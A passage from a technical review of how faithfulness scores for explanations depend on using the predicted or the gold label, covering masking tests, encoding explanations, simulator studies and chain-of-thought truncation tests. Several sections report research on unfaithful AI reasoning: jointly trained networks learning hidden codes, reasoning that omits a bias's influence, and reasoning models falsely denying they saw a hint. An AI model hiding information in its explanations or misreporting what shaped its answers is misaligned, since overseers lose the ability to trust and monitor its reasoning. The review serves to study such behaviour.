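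The code's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, fit this reading. The user chooses between the target and the top class with an option called "vis-cls" when generating the maps, then runs the masking test as a separate step.

The gain from explaining y must then come entirely from images that the model misclassified, since the maps for the other images stay the same. If the model got a fifth of the images wrong, the rise of 0.88 on the negative test would mean an average rise of 4.4 on those images. On this test, a map for y keeps the evidence for the correct class until last, so the model sometimes corrects its mistake as the rest of the image is masked. On the positive test, a map for ŷ masks the evidence for the wrong class first, which can also correct the mistake, but higher accuracy on this test counts against the map. Both tests therefore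 penalize a method for finding what caused an error, and giving the method the correct label can reduce that penalty.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) reuses these two columns for five models that match images to text. It does report results for rollout and raw attention when the target is y. On every model, these scores match those for ŷ to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the reference had changed.

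In their results, the choice of explained class changed some rankings. For SigLIP, one of the five models, rollout led CheferCAM (a later method from Chefer and colleagues) by 47.81 to 47.12 on the negative test when CheferCAM explained ŷ. When it explained y, CheferCAM led by 49.13 to 47.81. Grad-CAM's score on the smallest OpenCLIP model rose from 32.01 to 45.26 when it explained y instead of ŷ, which lifted it from last place to fifth of seven. If only the maps for misclassified images changed, a rise that large means the model misclassified at least 13 per cent of the images.

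The target column unfairly compares class-specific methods with methods like rollout, which cannot use the label. CheferCAM overtook rollout only when it was given the correct label. Neither column measures agreement with the model's predictions, so comparing the two does not show how much the choice of reference label matters.

### Selections that work as a code

An explanation method can reveal the label even when it isn't given one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* studies methods that train two networks together. The selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and the predictor uses only those features to predict the label. Because the networks are trained together, they can learn a code in which the choice of features indicates the label.

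L2X is one of these methods. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite a finding that some such methods, applied to images of handwritten digits, select a black background pixel that predicts the digit with more than 90 per cent accuracy. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit's shape, but its position can identify the digit. The selector might choose a pixel in one corner for every 3 and in another corner for every 7, even if both pixels are always black.

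The researchers used EVAL-X to expose the code. It replaces the predictor with a separate evaluator trained on inputs with random features missing. Because this training doesn't use the selector's choices, the evaluator cannot learn what they stand for. Given only a pixel that is always black, its predictions are little better than chance. REAL-X, from the same paper, trains its selector with this kind of evaluator from the start, so the two cannot develop a code.

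Changing the reference label would not expose such a code, because the selector and predictor could just as easily learn one for ŷ, and agreement would then be close to perfect. Exposing it depends on whether the evaluator has had a chance to learn the code. ROAR trains new models, which can learn it during retraining. A keep test uses the original model, which has had no such chance but may react unpredictably to an input with only one pixel left.

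Puli and colleagues give a general definition of such codes. An explanation is encoding if the method's choice of which features to highlight tells us more about the label than the values of those features alone. In their example, a method highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither feature is a sign of pneumonia, but anyone who knew the rule could diagnose patients from the highlights as accurately as from the full records.

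Codes can be subtler than this. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, the most informative test may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A method that highlights only the more informative image leaves out the troponin result that determined which image to highlight.

Puli and colleagues build a simplified version of this case with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it matches b with probability 0.9. An encoding method shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. They prove that ROAR gives this method the best possible score. EVAL-X gives its best score only to explanations that do not encode, but if the explanation can show only one coin, EVAL-X still scores the encoding method higher than one that always shows c.

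The scores can be calculated from their definitions. When the EVAL-X evaluator is given coin a or b, it assigns probability 0.7 to the label matching that coin, because its input does not show whether c made that coin the relevant one.

| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X log score |
|---|---|---|
| All three coins | No | −0.325 |
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −0.441 |
| Always a | No | −0.611 |
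| Always c | No | −0.693 |

A good EVAL-X score rules out a code like the one in the digit images, but the highlights may still omit part of what determined the selection.

Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does. They also used it to detect encoding in a language model's explanations of film reviews. But an explanation that always highlights the same feature cannot encode anything, so STRIPE-X must rank a method that always highlights hair colour above one that picks the right scan for each patient but leaves out the troponin result, even though a doctor might reasonably prefer the scan.

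## Do rankings differ in published experiments?

In theory, the choice of reference label can reverse a ranking of explanation methods, but few published experiments show how often it does. Most experiments report results for only one reference label. Others report results for two but also change the explained class, so we cannot tell which change affected the ranking. The experiment that best separates the two changes used text classifiers and produced only a few small reversals.

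### One name, several references

Papers on graph neural networks use "fidelity" for scores with different reference labels. Yuan and colleagues' formula can be read with either the predicted or the gold label, but *GInX-Eval* cites their survey for a version in which y is "the true label".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, use both references in one list of metrics. Their removal test, "fidelity", tracks the predicted label. For a graph G and an explanation S, it is

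fidelity = p_ŷ(G) − p_ŷ(G∖S)

Their keep test, "inverse fidelity", compares accuracy on the explanation with accuracy on the full graph, so it uses the gold label:

inverse fidelity = average of [1(ŷ′ = y) − 1(ŷ = y)]

In the notation of the five cases, the second score is D − B. An explanation method that reproduces every prediction gets 0, and one that also corrects some of the model's errors gets more than 0. A method that finds the causes of the model's mistakes therefore gets a better score for this in the removal test but not in the keep test, although the survey lists both scores as measures of faithfulness.

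Longa and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining only correct predictions, where the two references coincide.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) tracks the classifier's task performance as more of the highest-ranked words are masked. Task performance is normally measured against gold labels.

Recent papers still differ in which label they use. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) repeats Chefer and colleagues' masking tests on 4,000 ImageNet images and records top-1 accuracy, which is measured against gold labels.

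Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, study models that make predictions from databases. They hide some of the columns and measure how far the model's output moves from its output on the full database. Their classification tasks all have two classes, such as whether a paper will be cited within six months, so taking the absolute shift in probability for each prediction gives the same score for either label. The choice between predicted and true values does matter for their regression tasks, such as predicting a racing driver's average finishing position, because a prediction can move away from the model's original output and towards the true result.

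Software can set the reference without the user noticing. In PyTorch Geometric, the user sets the explanation type to "model", which takes the target from the model's prediction, or "phenomenon", which requires the user to supply the target, normally from the dataset. Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, takes an array of labels along with the inputs. If the user passes in the dataset's labels, the gold label becomes the reference in metrics that track the output for one class. If Quantus also generates the explanations, the gold label becomes the explained class too. To test faithfulness to the model's predictions, the user has to pass in those predictions instead.

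### Two targets on ten networks

Amara and colleagues ran their GraphFramEx experiments with both the gold label ("phenomenon") and the predicted label ("model") as the target. They compared twelve explanation methods on ten real networks. These included Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each item's features, and Occlusion, which removes one link at a time and records how much the prediction changes. As baselines, they also scored links at random or by distance from the item being classified. In the main comparison, every explanation contained ten links.

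They combined each target with two ways of applying an explanation. A soft mask gives each selected link a weight between 0 and 1, and a hard mask keeps it at full strength. The characterization score combines the keep and removal tests, and Saliency had the highest average score across the ten networks and all four settings. Occlusion came first when the target was the predicted label and the masks were hard, but it took about 10,000 times as long to run as Saliency.

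Occlusion also beat Saliency on three individual networks when the target was the predicted label. Amara and colleagues mention no such exceptions for the gold label. The table sorts the networks by the accuracy of the model being explained.

| Network | Accuracy | Error rate (ε) | Did Occlusion beat Saliency when the target was ŷ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 92.6% | 7.4% | Yes |
| Cora | 80.3% | 19.7% | No |
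| PubMed | 77.9% | 22.1% | No |
| CiteSeer | 67.6% | 32.4% | No |
| Chameleon | 63.2% | 36.8% | No |
| Wisconsin | 53.5% | 46.5% | Yes |
| Cornell | 53.2% | 46.8% | No |
| Texas | 51.1% | 48.9% | No |
| Squirrel | 37.6% | 62.4% | No |
| Actor | 28.6% | 71.4% | Yes |

The choice of reference label can change a ranking more when a model makes more errors, but these exceptions do not follow the error rate. They include both the most accurate model and the least accurate one.

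These results also cannot show the effect of the reference label alone, because switching the target in GraphFramEx changes the explained class too, and therefore changes the explanations of wrong predictions.

Neither change affects correct predictions, so the 2ε limit on how far a lead can move still applies to each fidelity score. A lead in the characterization score can move further when one of the score's two parts is low. But for the less accurate models, the limit is so large that it rules out very little. On Wisconsin, for example, it is 93 percentage points. Amara and colleagues plot the scores instead of tabulating them, so the actual leads are hard to compare with the limit.

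Other details of the test can change a ranking even when the reference stays the same. *GInX-Eval* compared deleting links from a graph with setting their weights to zero, using the gold label for both. The three best explanation methods differed between the two versions on five of six datasets.

Amara and colleagues also split the predictions on five networks into correct and wrong ones. Scores were generally lower on the wrong predictions, and Saliency was the only method that still explained them well. This suggests that including wrong predictions could affect a ranking, since methods that score similarly on correct predictions may differ on wrong ones. However, the lower scores may come partly from the formula for phenomenon fidelity, which ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. Such changes are possible on all ten networks, since each has at least three classes.

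They conclude that evaluations of inaccurate models favour gradient-based methods. This seems too broad, because integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are also gradient-based and neither did well on the wrong predictions.

### Separate tests for right and wrong predictions

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, also separated correct predictions from errors, but used a different test for each group. Their network sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with an accuracy of 46.3 per cent. They compared two attribution methods, using both to explain the gold label. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, so its scores are never negative. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score for a class back through the network and can give a word a negative score,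 meaning that the word counts against the class.

The researchers used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and looked for a fall in accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first and looked for a rise. Correcting a mistake therefore counts as a success, unlike in an ordinary removal test scored against the gold label.

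LRP had the largest effect in both tests. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the errors. Arras and colleagues explain that sensitivity analysis mostly gives its lowest scores to words with no influence, not to words that count against the correct class. The test needed negative scores, which this method cannot give, so its poor result doesn't show that it is bad at finding what caused an error.

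The same pattern appeared with a different kind of network in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). LRP did best on both correctly classified and misclassified documents, and deleting the words that sensitivity analysis ranked lowest had less effect than deleting random words. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) added a test that is fairer to methods without negative scores, in which it explained the predicted label of misclassified documents and deleted the highest-ranked words first. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) kept the split between correct and wrong predictions and compared a wider range of methods, including several versions of LRP.

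These experiments show how methods perform on errors, but they don't compare the two reference labels. A rise in accuracy on misclassified sentences measures only corrections (case D). It doesn't count changes from one mistake to another (case E), which would lower agreement. If Arras and colleagues had pooled all the sentences in one removal test, no lead under one reference, however large, would have guaranteed the same order under the other, because the network's error rate of 53.7 per cent was too high.

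### The same explanations scored both ways

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) comes closest to isolating the reference label. Treviso and Martins pass the highlighted words to a simulator, usually a simple model, which guesses the label. They report how often the guess matches the classifier's prediction and how often it matches the gold label. Both scores use the same highlights and guesses, and no explanation method receives the gold label, so only the reference changes.

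These two scores correspond to agreement and reduced-input accuracy, with the simulator's guess in place of ŷ′. Because a separate model reads the highlights, the scores don't show how the classifier itself would respond to the reduced inputs. None of the graph or sentiment experiments above compares agreement with reduced-input accuracy while holding the explanations fixed, although anyone who has recorded ŷ′ could calculate both without running the model again.

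For their main classifier, Treviso and Martins compared four ways of choosing a fixed number of words: at random, by attention weights, by gradients, and by erasure, which repeatedly blanks out the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier. On all five datasets, attention ranked first, erasure second, gradients third and random words last, whether the reference was the predicted or the gold label, so none of the 30 pairwise comparisons (six per dataset) reversed.

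The table shows attention's lead over gradients in percentage points.

| Dataset | Error rate (ε) | Lead against ŷ | Lead against y | Lead that guarantees the same order (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 13.8% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 27.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.2% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 16.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.7% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 24.2% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
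| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 21.7% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 43.3 |

Only the leads of the other three methods over random words on IMDB were large enough to guarantee the same order under both references. The other 27 of the 30 rankings could have reversed, but none did. The largest change in a lead was 5.6 points, for attention over random words on Yelp, where a change of up to 48.4 points was possible.

The IMDB results show why the rankings were so stable. IMDB has two classes, so C + D = ε, and the two scores add up to 2A + ε. We can therefore use the published figures to calculate how often the simulator matched the classifier's correct predictions and how often it repeated its errors.

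| How the words were chosen | Correct predictions matched | Errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95% | 72% |
| Erasure | 94% | 71% |
| Gradients | 88% | 64% |
| At random | 69% | 54% |

Methods that were better at conveying the classifier's correct predictions were also better at conveying its mistakes. Scoring against the gold label penalises them for conveying mistakes, but the mistakes are too few to change the ranking. Compared with random words, attention lets the simulator match the classifier's correct predictions on an extra 24 per cent of all reviews and its errors on an extra 1.5 per cent.

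### Small reversals and false alarms

The full test sets contain three reversals, all between methods with almost equal scores. Treviso and Martins also trained classifiers whose attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero. For each one, they compared highlighting a fixed number of words with highlighting every word that had a non-zero weight.

| Dataset and type of attention | Error rate (ε) | Fixed-length lead against ŷ | Fixed-length lead against y |
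|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 1.5-entmax | 8.3% | +0.77 | −0.36 |
| IMDB, sparsemax | 8.5% | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| AG News, 1.5-entmax | 3.7% | −0.01 | +0.01 |

In the first row, fixed-length highlights reproduced about 0.2 points more of the classifier's correct predictions and about 0.6 points more of its errors, both as shares of all reviews. The ranking therefore depended on the errors. The classifier made enough errors for a much larger reversal, but the methods behaved too similarly to produce one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

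Treviso and Martins warn that agreement is comparable only between methods that explain the same classifier, so it would be a mistake to count the larger reversals that appear between classifiers in the same results. On Yelp, for example, a classifier that selects its own rationales had higher agreement than attention on the main classifier (84.9 against 81.0 per cent), but the simulator's accuracy was lower with those rationales (66.9 against 70.2 per cent). The classifier that selects its own rationales is less accurate than the main one (70.1 against 75.8 per cent), so a simulator that imitates it well will copy more mistakes.

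They also ran a smaller experiment with 200 examples each from IMDB and SNLI. On SNLI, one fixed-length method led its variable-length counterpart by 6 points when scored against the predicted label and trailed it by 2 when scored against the gold label. The 2-point gap is only four examples, and on the full test set the fixed-length method led under both references.

The smaller experiment also used people as simulators. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people saw selected words from the first sentence and all of the second. When the words were chosen by erasure, their guesses matched the gold label 83.5 per cent of the time but the classifier's prediction only 72.5 per cent. So in at least 11 per cent of all cases, they gave the correct answer and the classifier did not. The choice of reference label changed the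 scores greatly, but it did not change the ranking of the methods that explained the main classifier.

Changing the simulator did change that order. Treviso and Martins trained one method together with the machine simulator, rewarding the pair when the simulator's guess matched the classifier's prediction. On SNLI, this method ranked first under both references when the machine was the simulator, with 93.5 per cent agreement. When people were the simulators, it ranked last under both, and agreement fell to 58.0 per cent. The researchers had tried to stop the pair from developing a code by banning very common words from the highlights and often hiding the prediction from the explanation method. This gap suggests that the machine simulator may still have learned to use signals that meant nothing to people.

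## Which answer should a simulator or a shortened chain of thought be scored against?

The people who acted as simulators for Treviso and Martins often solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Any test that uses a simulator can go wrong in this way. This matters most for explanations in words, because researchers often test them with simulators.

An evaluator can also test a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, by cutting it short and seeing whether the answer changes. This test is possible because the model takes the reasoning as input when it produces its answer. In both kinds of test, the evaluator can compare the result with the model's original answer or with the correct one.

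### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps a simulator predict the explained model's output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) score the simulator against the model's predicted label, ŷ. They point out that if the correct answer is A and the model chose B, comparing the model's explanation with a human one rewards the explanation for defending A.

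Their simulator is a language model trained on the explained model's answers. During training they sometimes hide the input x or the explanation e, so that the simulator learns to guess from either one alone. They then collect three guesses for each example: from x and e together, from x alone and from e alone. Write 1(ŷ | x, e) for a function that equals 1 if the guess from x and e matches ŷ, and 0 otherwise. The gain from an explanation is

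gain = 1(ŷ | x, e) − 1(ŷ | x)

The guess from e alone shows whether the explanation simply gives the answer away. If that guess matches ŷ, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS₁ is the average gain over leaking explanations and LAS₀ the average over the rest. The final score, leakage-adjusted simulatability, is

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault. They estimate that about 85 per cent of human explanations leak in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. The equal weights keep the many leaking explanations from dominating the score, as in this invented example.

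| Explanations | Number | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +0.20 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 4 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 94 | +0.16 |

The plain average is +0.16, but LAS is 0. The explanations helped only when they gave the answer away. A drawback of LAS is that each non-leaking explanation here counts nine times as much as a leaking one, so a few unusual examples can change the score a lot. At the leakage rate of e-SNLI's human explanations, 3 per cent of the examples would account for half the weight in the score.

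### The same difference against the gold label

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, also define simulatability in terms of the predicted label, but their experiments use the gold label:

rationale quality = accuracy(input + rationale) − accuracy(input)

They made the change because some outputs had no predicted label for a simulator to guess. They were testing whether a model's answers and rationales got worse together as they added noise, and under heavy noise they often could not extract an answer from the model's text.

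The two versions of the score can differ when the model is wrong. A rationale that supports the model's answer should not make that answer harder to guess, so the score against ŷ should not normally be negative. But a rationale for a wrong answer can lead the simulator away from the gold label and lower the gold-label score. For a model that produced its answer and rationale together, the gold-label score was −0.86 points on e-SNLI and about −6 on both versions of CoS-E. Human-written rationales, which explain the correct answer, scored +7.77 on e-SNLI and around +20 on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can result from either poor rationales or many wrong answers by the model.

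Even perfectly informative explanations can get a negative score against gold labels. Suppose every explanation states the model's answer and the simulator always repeats it. The simulator's accuracy with explanations then equals the model's accuracy, 1 − ε. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the simulator is right 85 per cent of the time without explanations, the score is −5 points, even though the explanations let the simulator predict every answer the model gives. The score is negative whenever the simulator without explanations is more accurate than the model.

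*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula, also with gold labels. Its question-answering model was 57.0 per cent accurate without rationales. A model trained to use generated rationales in the style of CoS-E was 43.9 per cent accurate when given them, a score of −13.1 points. Rationales in the style of ECQA, a more carefully written set for the same questions, scored −12.36.

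These scores could not have used the predicted label, because the model that generated the rationales was given the question and the options but produced only a rationale, not an answer. The negative scores show that the rationales were little help in finding the correct answer, but they can't measure faithfulness to a prediction the model never made.

Sun and colleagues also show how much leakage can raise a gold-label score. Human-written CoS-E rationales raised accuracy to 78.46 per cent, but 547 of the 1,221 rationales gave away the answer without adding background knowledge. For example, the rationale for a question about where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop". Accuracy was 96.34 per cent on those 547 questions and 57.97 per cent on the 533 whose rationales neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge. Sun and colleagues suggest that LAS might be a better measure.

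### The simulator that solves the task

Scoring against the predicted label doesn't stop a simulator from ignoring the explanation. If a model is 95 per cent accurate, a simulator that always gives the correct answer will agree with it on 95 per cent of inputs. In general, such a simulator's agreement is 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate. Even a perfect explanation could add only ε, or 5 points in this case, so good and bad explanations will get similar scores.

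Switching to the gold label would make this worse, because the simulator that ignores the explanation would score 100 per cent, while one that predicted every one of the model's answers would score 95.

Subtracting a no-explanation baseline, as LAS does, removes the credit for solving the task, but the largest possible gain is still 5 points. An evaluator can raise that limit by choosing more inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on half the test inputs, a simulator that always gives the correct answer scores 50 per cent and a perfect simulator scores 100. The evaluator needs gold labels only to choose the inputs, and still scores the simulator against the predicted labels.

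*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to test concept-based explanations. These explanations describe patterns in a classifier's internal activity by the words that activate them most, and show which patterns matter for each class. The simulator is a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. It reads a description of the task and, depending on the test, 20 examples with the classifier's predictions and some explanations. It then predicts the classifier's answers on 20 new texts, without explanations of those texts because they could reveal the answers. The classifier had misclassified exactly half of the 40 texts.

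The experiments covered four datasets, five classifiers and 24,560 combinations of settings. When the simulator was given real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no clear difference to its score. Poché and colleagues suggest that it was solving the task and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Across all settings, non-negative matrix factorization was the best method for finding concepts, while two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. Non-negative matrix factorization also ranked first with both Gemini models used as simulators in a smaller set of experiments.

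### What happened when researchers checked the simulators

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work with six datasets and four newer simulators, and also tested attributions and written rationales. Again, the classifier had misclassified half of the sampled texts.

With real class names, three of the four simulators averaged between 0.64 and 0.68, and concept explanations generally added only 1 to 3 points. Attributions reliably helped one simulator, and rationales helped none of them. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

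The clearest evidence that simulators solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers came from the IMDB film reviews. Their answers matched the classifier's only 45 to 53 per cent of the time. Without example predictions, they matched the gold label more than 90 per cent of the time. Since IMDB has two classes and the classifier had mislabelled about half the reviews, these figures imply that the simulators repeated at most about 13 per cent of its mistakes. The scores near 50 per cent therefore came from labelling the reviews correctly, not from random guessing.

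Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, did not solve the problem and generally lowered their scores. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

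Including many errors helps less than the simple calculation suggests. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the class names. Always giving the gold label would score 0.5, so the simulators must have repeated at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Many models may make some of these errors, because the text is ambiguous or the gold label is wrong. An evaluator therefore needs a no-explanation baseline even on a sample of errors.

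Hiding the class names also lets an explanation score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that describes each class by its own name, so that "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but the simulator can use it to decode the labels and go back to solving the task. With hidden names, this explanation scored 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation. With real names, its score differed from the no-explanation baseline by only 0.2 points.

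They recommend including an empty explanation like this as a baseline, along with more errors, several simulators and tasks the simulators cannot easily solve. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the advice to use difficult tasks. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. A stronger model might be better at imitating a classifier when told to, but it would also find the original task easier.

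Another option is to have the simulator read the model's explanation for one question and predict the model's answer to a slightly altered one. The reference label is the model's own answer to the altered question. The explanation cannot state that answer directly, because the model wrote it for the original question. Poché and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who used this kind of test and found that language models do not explain themselves consistently. They also report that, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, chains of thought helped simulators much more than attributions put into words. But the simulator can also solve the altered question itself, so alterations are most informative when they change the model's answer in ways that the correct answer does not predict.

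### Cutting a chain of thought short

When the explanation is a chain of thought, the explained model can replace the simulator. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In both tests, they counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave after its original reasoning.

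The answer after shortened or corrupted reasoning, ŷ′, is scored against the predicted label ŷ, which is the model's answer after the full reasoning. If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning that the model would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Measuring changes in accuracy would lead to very different conclusions about how much the model relies on its reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of the answers but raised accuracy by only 15 points. The remaining changes, on at least 45 per cent of the questions, either offset each other's effect on accuracy or replaced one wrong answer with another. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest rate of changed answers when the reasoning was shortened, although reasoning improved accuracy by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible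 way to continue a text, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, but the model still relied on reasoning more than it did on some tasks where reasoning helped.

Lanham and colleagues do use accuracy for two other tests. In one, they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots to see whether the model benefits merely from having more text to process before it answers, and accuracy did not rise. In the other, they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning in case the original wording carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. The gold label suits these tests because their purpose is to find out what makes reasoning improve performance. But, as with compressed models, individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, so someone who wants to know whether the wording affected a particular answer should compare the answer after paraphrasing with the original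 one.

In the mistake test, the model continues reasoning after the inserted error, so it may explicitly correct the error and return to its original answer. The test then counts the answer as unchanged, which looks like evidence that the answer did not depend on the reasoning, even though the new reasoning led to it.

### Accurate models have fewer answers to change

A score that compares answers with the model's original ones still depends on the gold label, because the share of changed answers cannot exceed the sum of the model's error rates with and without reasoning. The same kind of limit applied in the earlier comparison of an old model with an updated one.

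The last column of this table applies that limit to the accuracies Lanham and colleagues report. Their early-answering score is higher when cutting the reasoning short changes more answers.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early-answering score | Most answers that reasoning could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 8% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 22% |
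| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 34% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 61% |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 63% |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 78% |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 100% |
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 100% |

The early-answering scores rise in almost the same order as the limits, with only TruthfulQA slightly out of place. Much of the difference between tasks could therefore reflect how often the model would have answered correctly without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest something similar for AQuA and LogiQA, where the model may rely on reasoning because it does badly without it.

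A model that can reach the answer without its written reasoning deserves a low score if the score measures dependence on that text. The low score doesn't show that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the model could work out the answer internally and then accurately describe the steps it used. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning the model depends on can be unfaithful.

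The distinction affects how we read their results on model size. They compared answers with and without reasoning for a family of models. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models. They found similar patterns in some of them, but noticed that weak models can also give the same answer for an uninteresting reason: some tend to choose a particular letter whatever the question. To allow for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They then calculated

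normalized unfaithfulness = same-answer rate with and without reasoning / same-letter rate after shuffling

Differences in accuracy accounted for 2.5 per cent of the variation in unfaithfulness before this correction (R² = 0.025) and 74 per cent after it. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and they caution against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

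However, some of that 74 per cent probably comes from the correction itself. Suppose each question has four options. A model that always chooses A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and the same letter after the options are shuffled, so its normalized score is 1 / 1 = 1. A model that is always right also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but shuffling leaves the correct answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The correction removes the effect of a preference for one letter but also raises the scores of accurate models. The limit on changed answers does not depend on this correction, so the concern about accuracy remains.

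The same concern applies when researchers compare ways of prompting a single model. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model changed its answer most often when the researchers corrupted reasoning from "factored decomposition", which splits a question into subquestions. The methods ranked in the same order on every task. Readers also need each method's accuracy to interpret that ranking, because a method that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer makes its answer more likely to change.

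Bentham and colleagues propose finding the parameters that store the information in a reasoning step, altering them, and checking whether this changes the answer more than altering random parameters does. Tutek and colleagues (2025) have since developed a measure based on making models unlearn reasoning steps. Such a test might detect that a model relies on a step even if the model doesn't need to write it down.

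### Answers that follow a hint

Other experiments change the question instead of the reasoning. The evaluator adds something that favors a particular answer, such as a hint, and checks whether the model follows it and whether its reasoning mentions it. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used biased example questions and found that the model's answers followed the bias while its reasoning gave other grounds for them.

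If the hint favors a wrong answer, the evaluator can ask the same questions with and without it and report the fall in accuracy. This measures how much damage the hint does, but it can miss many of the answers that the hint changed.

| Effect of adding the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right answer changes to the suggested one | 20 |
| A different wrong answer changes to the suggested one | 12 |
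| Wrong answer changes to the right one | 2 |
| No change | 66 |

Accuracy falls by 18 points, but 32 answers move to the suggested option. To test faithfulness, the evaluator should check whether the reasoning mentions the hint in all 32 cases, including the 12 where the model would have been wrong anyway. The evaluator can find these cases only by comparing each answer with the model's answer without the hint. If the hint had pointed to the correct option, accuracy would have risen, and an evaluator looking for a fall would have found nothing, however often the reasoning omitted the hint's influence.

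Some answers would also change if the evaluator asked the same question twice, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The evaluator can estimate how many of the 32 changes to expect by chance by repeating the questions without a hint.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which some models trained to reason at length denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. A false denial is strong evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Not mentioning the hint is harder to interpret, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely and find a good argument for it. If the model writes down that argument and relies on it, its stated reasoning is incomplete but still gives part of why it chose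 the answer.

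## What does agreement with the predicted label fail to detect?

Agreement with the predicted label does not detect when a model gives the same answer with much less confidence or reaches it in a different way. Agreement can also be high or low because of how the model handles damaged inputs, regardless of the explanation's quality. Using the gold label instead solves almost none of these problems.

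### What a matching label can hide

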